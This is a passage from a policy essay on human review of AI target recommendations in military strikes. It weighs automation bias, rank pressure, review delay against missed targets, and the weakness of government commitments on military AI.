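Much of this is right. A lieutenant with 90 seconds should not have to decide how many civilian deaths a junior militant is worth. Evidence from Gaza also supports setting limits in advance, because strikes became much harder to carry out when the Israeli army lowered the number of civilian deaths it permitted.

But his argument depends on the reviewer having no more information than the system, which is often false. An analyst can open a newer image, call a nearby unit or check whether the building has a website. At Minab the classification was years out of date, and even the best balance between the two risks would not have corrected it.

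Watching for system-wide failure would also miss many individual mistakes. Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent. Over 200 strikes, an operator would expect four mistaken strikes instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. The operator may also learn about those errors months later, or never.

Moving the decision to the design stage doesn't remove the influence of rank. An engineer can be as reluctant to contradict a general about a threshold as an analyst is to contradict a colonel about a target. A limit in the software protects civilians only if the commander who wants more targets can't change it. In Gaza, an officer said, the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets.

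Summers accepts that oversight can't keep its present form if armed forces target at machine speed, but concludes that they should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate these systems, which judgements must remain human. He also wants them to use the same technology to improve oversight. For example, software could compare old and new images of every fixed target and hold back any site that had changed. His distinction between "could we" and "should we" is a reply to Santoro. Engineers can encode many legal and military limits, but no fixed rule determines whether killing a particular commander is worth breaking up a coalition.

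Santoro would keep people involved and Summers wants better machines, but the two positions are closer than they first appear. A force could set firm limits in advance and still let a reviewer stop a strike when the facts look wrong. The reviewer's power to stop a strike matters most in cases that the people who set the limits did not foresee.

### Friendly lives and missed targets

Commanders' more immediate objection is that a launcher that escapes during a careful review may kill their own soldiers ten minutes later. Talbert, who favours slowing some decisions, accepts that in a war between major powers "slow can be dead", and that missile defence may have to run at machine speed.

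The downside of an extra check depends mostly on the kind of target. Suppose a targeting cell has 100 recommendations, 90 of them valid, and an extra check catches five of the ten wrong ones without rejecting any valid target. The delay still lets some valid targets escape.

| Kind of target | Valid targets that escape | A wrong strike must be this many times as bad as a missed target |
|---|---|---|
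| Buildings (1 percent escape) | about 1 | 0.2 |
| Vehicles likely to move (10 percent) | 9 | 1.8 |
| Launchers about to fire (50 percent) | 45 | 9 |

The escape rates are invented, but other plausible numbers would show similar differences between the rows. For buildings, the check is worthwhile even if a commander thinks a missed target is several times worse than a wrong strike. For a launcher about to fire on a crowded base, many reasonable people would skip the check. A single standard for all three cases would either endanger soldiers or allow careless strikes on schools.

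Commanders can therefore keep the slow checks for targets that will still be there tomorrow, and do as much of the checking as possible in advance for the others. Delay has military drawbacks, but so do mistakes. The Joint Staff and the commands told the inspectors that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from other work, so acting faster does not always help the military succeed.

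The weak point is who decides that a target is urgent. Some US cells reportedly used the self-defence label to avoid review, and an "urgent" label would invite the same abuse. Someone outside the cell should check a sample of the "urgent" labels after the strikes.

### What governments have promised

Governments have made many commitments on military AI, but few address the causes of deference. The most specific is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Its signatories agree they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but it is not legally binding. Momentum has since weakened, and at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, only 35 of 85 countries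 signed a new set of principles. The United States and China did not sign.

UN talks in Geneva deal with lethal autonomous weapons. Software that recommends a target to an officer is at the edge of that subject or outside it. The Cove notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them. The talks work by consensus and had produced no treaty by early October 2026.

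National policies and alliance principles use similar words. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Australia's policy of March 2026 requires lawful use, adherence to values and proportionate controls, but according to The Cove it does not yet define the standard for a commander who receives an AI recommendation. None of this wording sets a minimum review time or covers what happens when a junior officer disagrees with a senior one.

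The United States has also withdrawn from some of the cooperation it helped to start on protecting civilians in combat. Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, reported that it sent no delegation to a September meeting on the subject at NATO headquarters.

So governments have recognised trust in the machine as a problem and prescribed training for it, but have left rank and tempo to each command. The Cove's article comes closest to addressing tempo. It asks the Australian military to publish a grid of standards that vary with the stage of targeting, the AI's role and whether a strike is planned, dynamic or urgent. The author leaves the grid for the military to fill in and closes by reminding officers that they can say no, but the grid doesn't cover what a commander may do to an officer who refuses.
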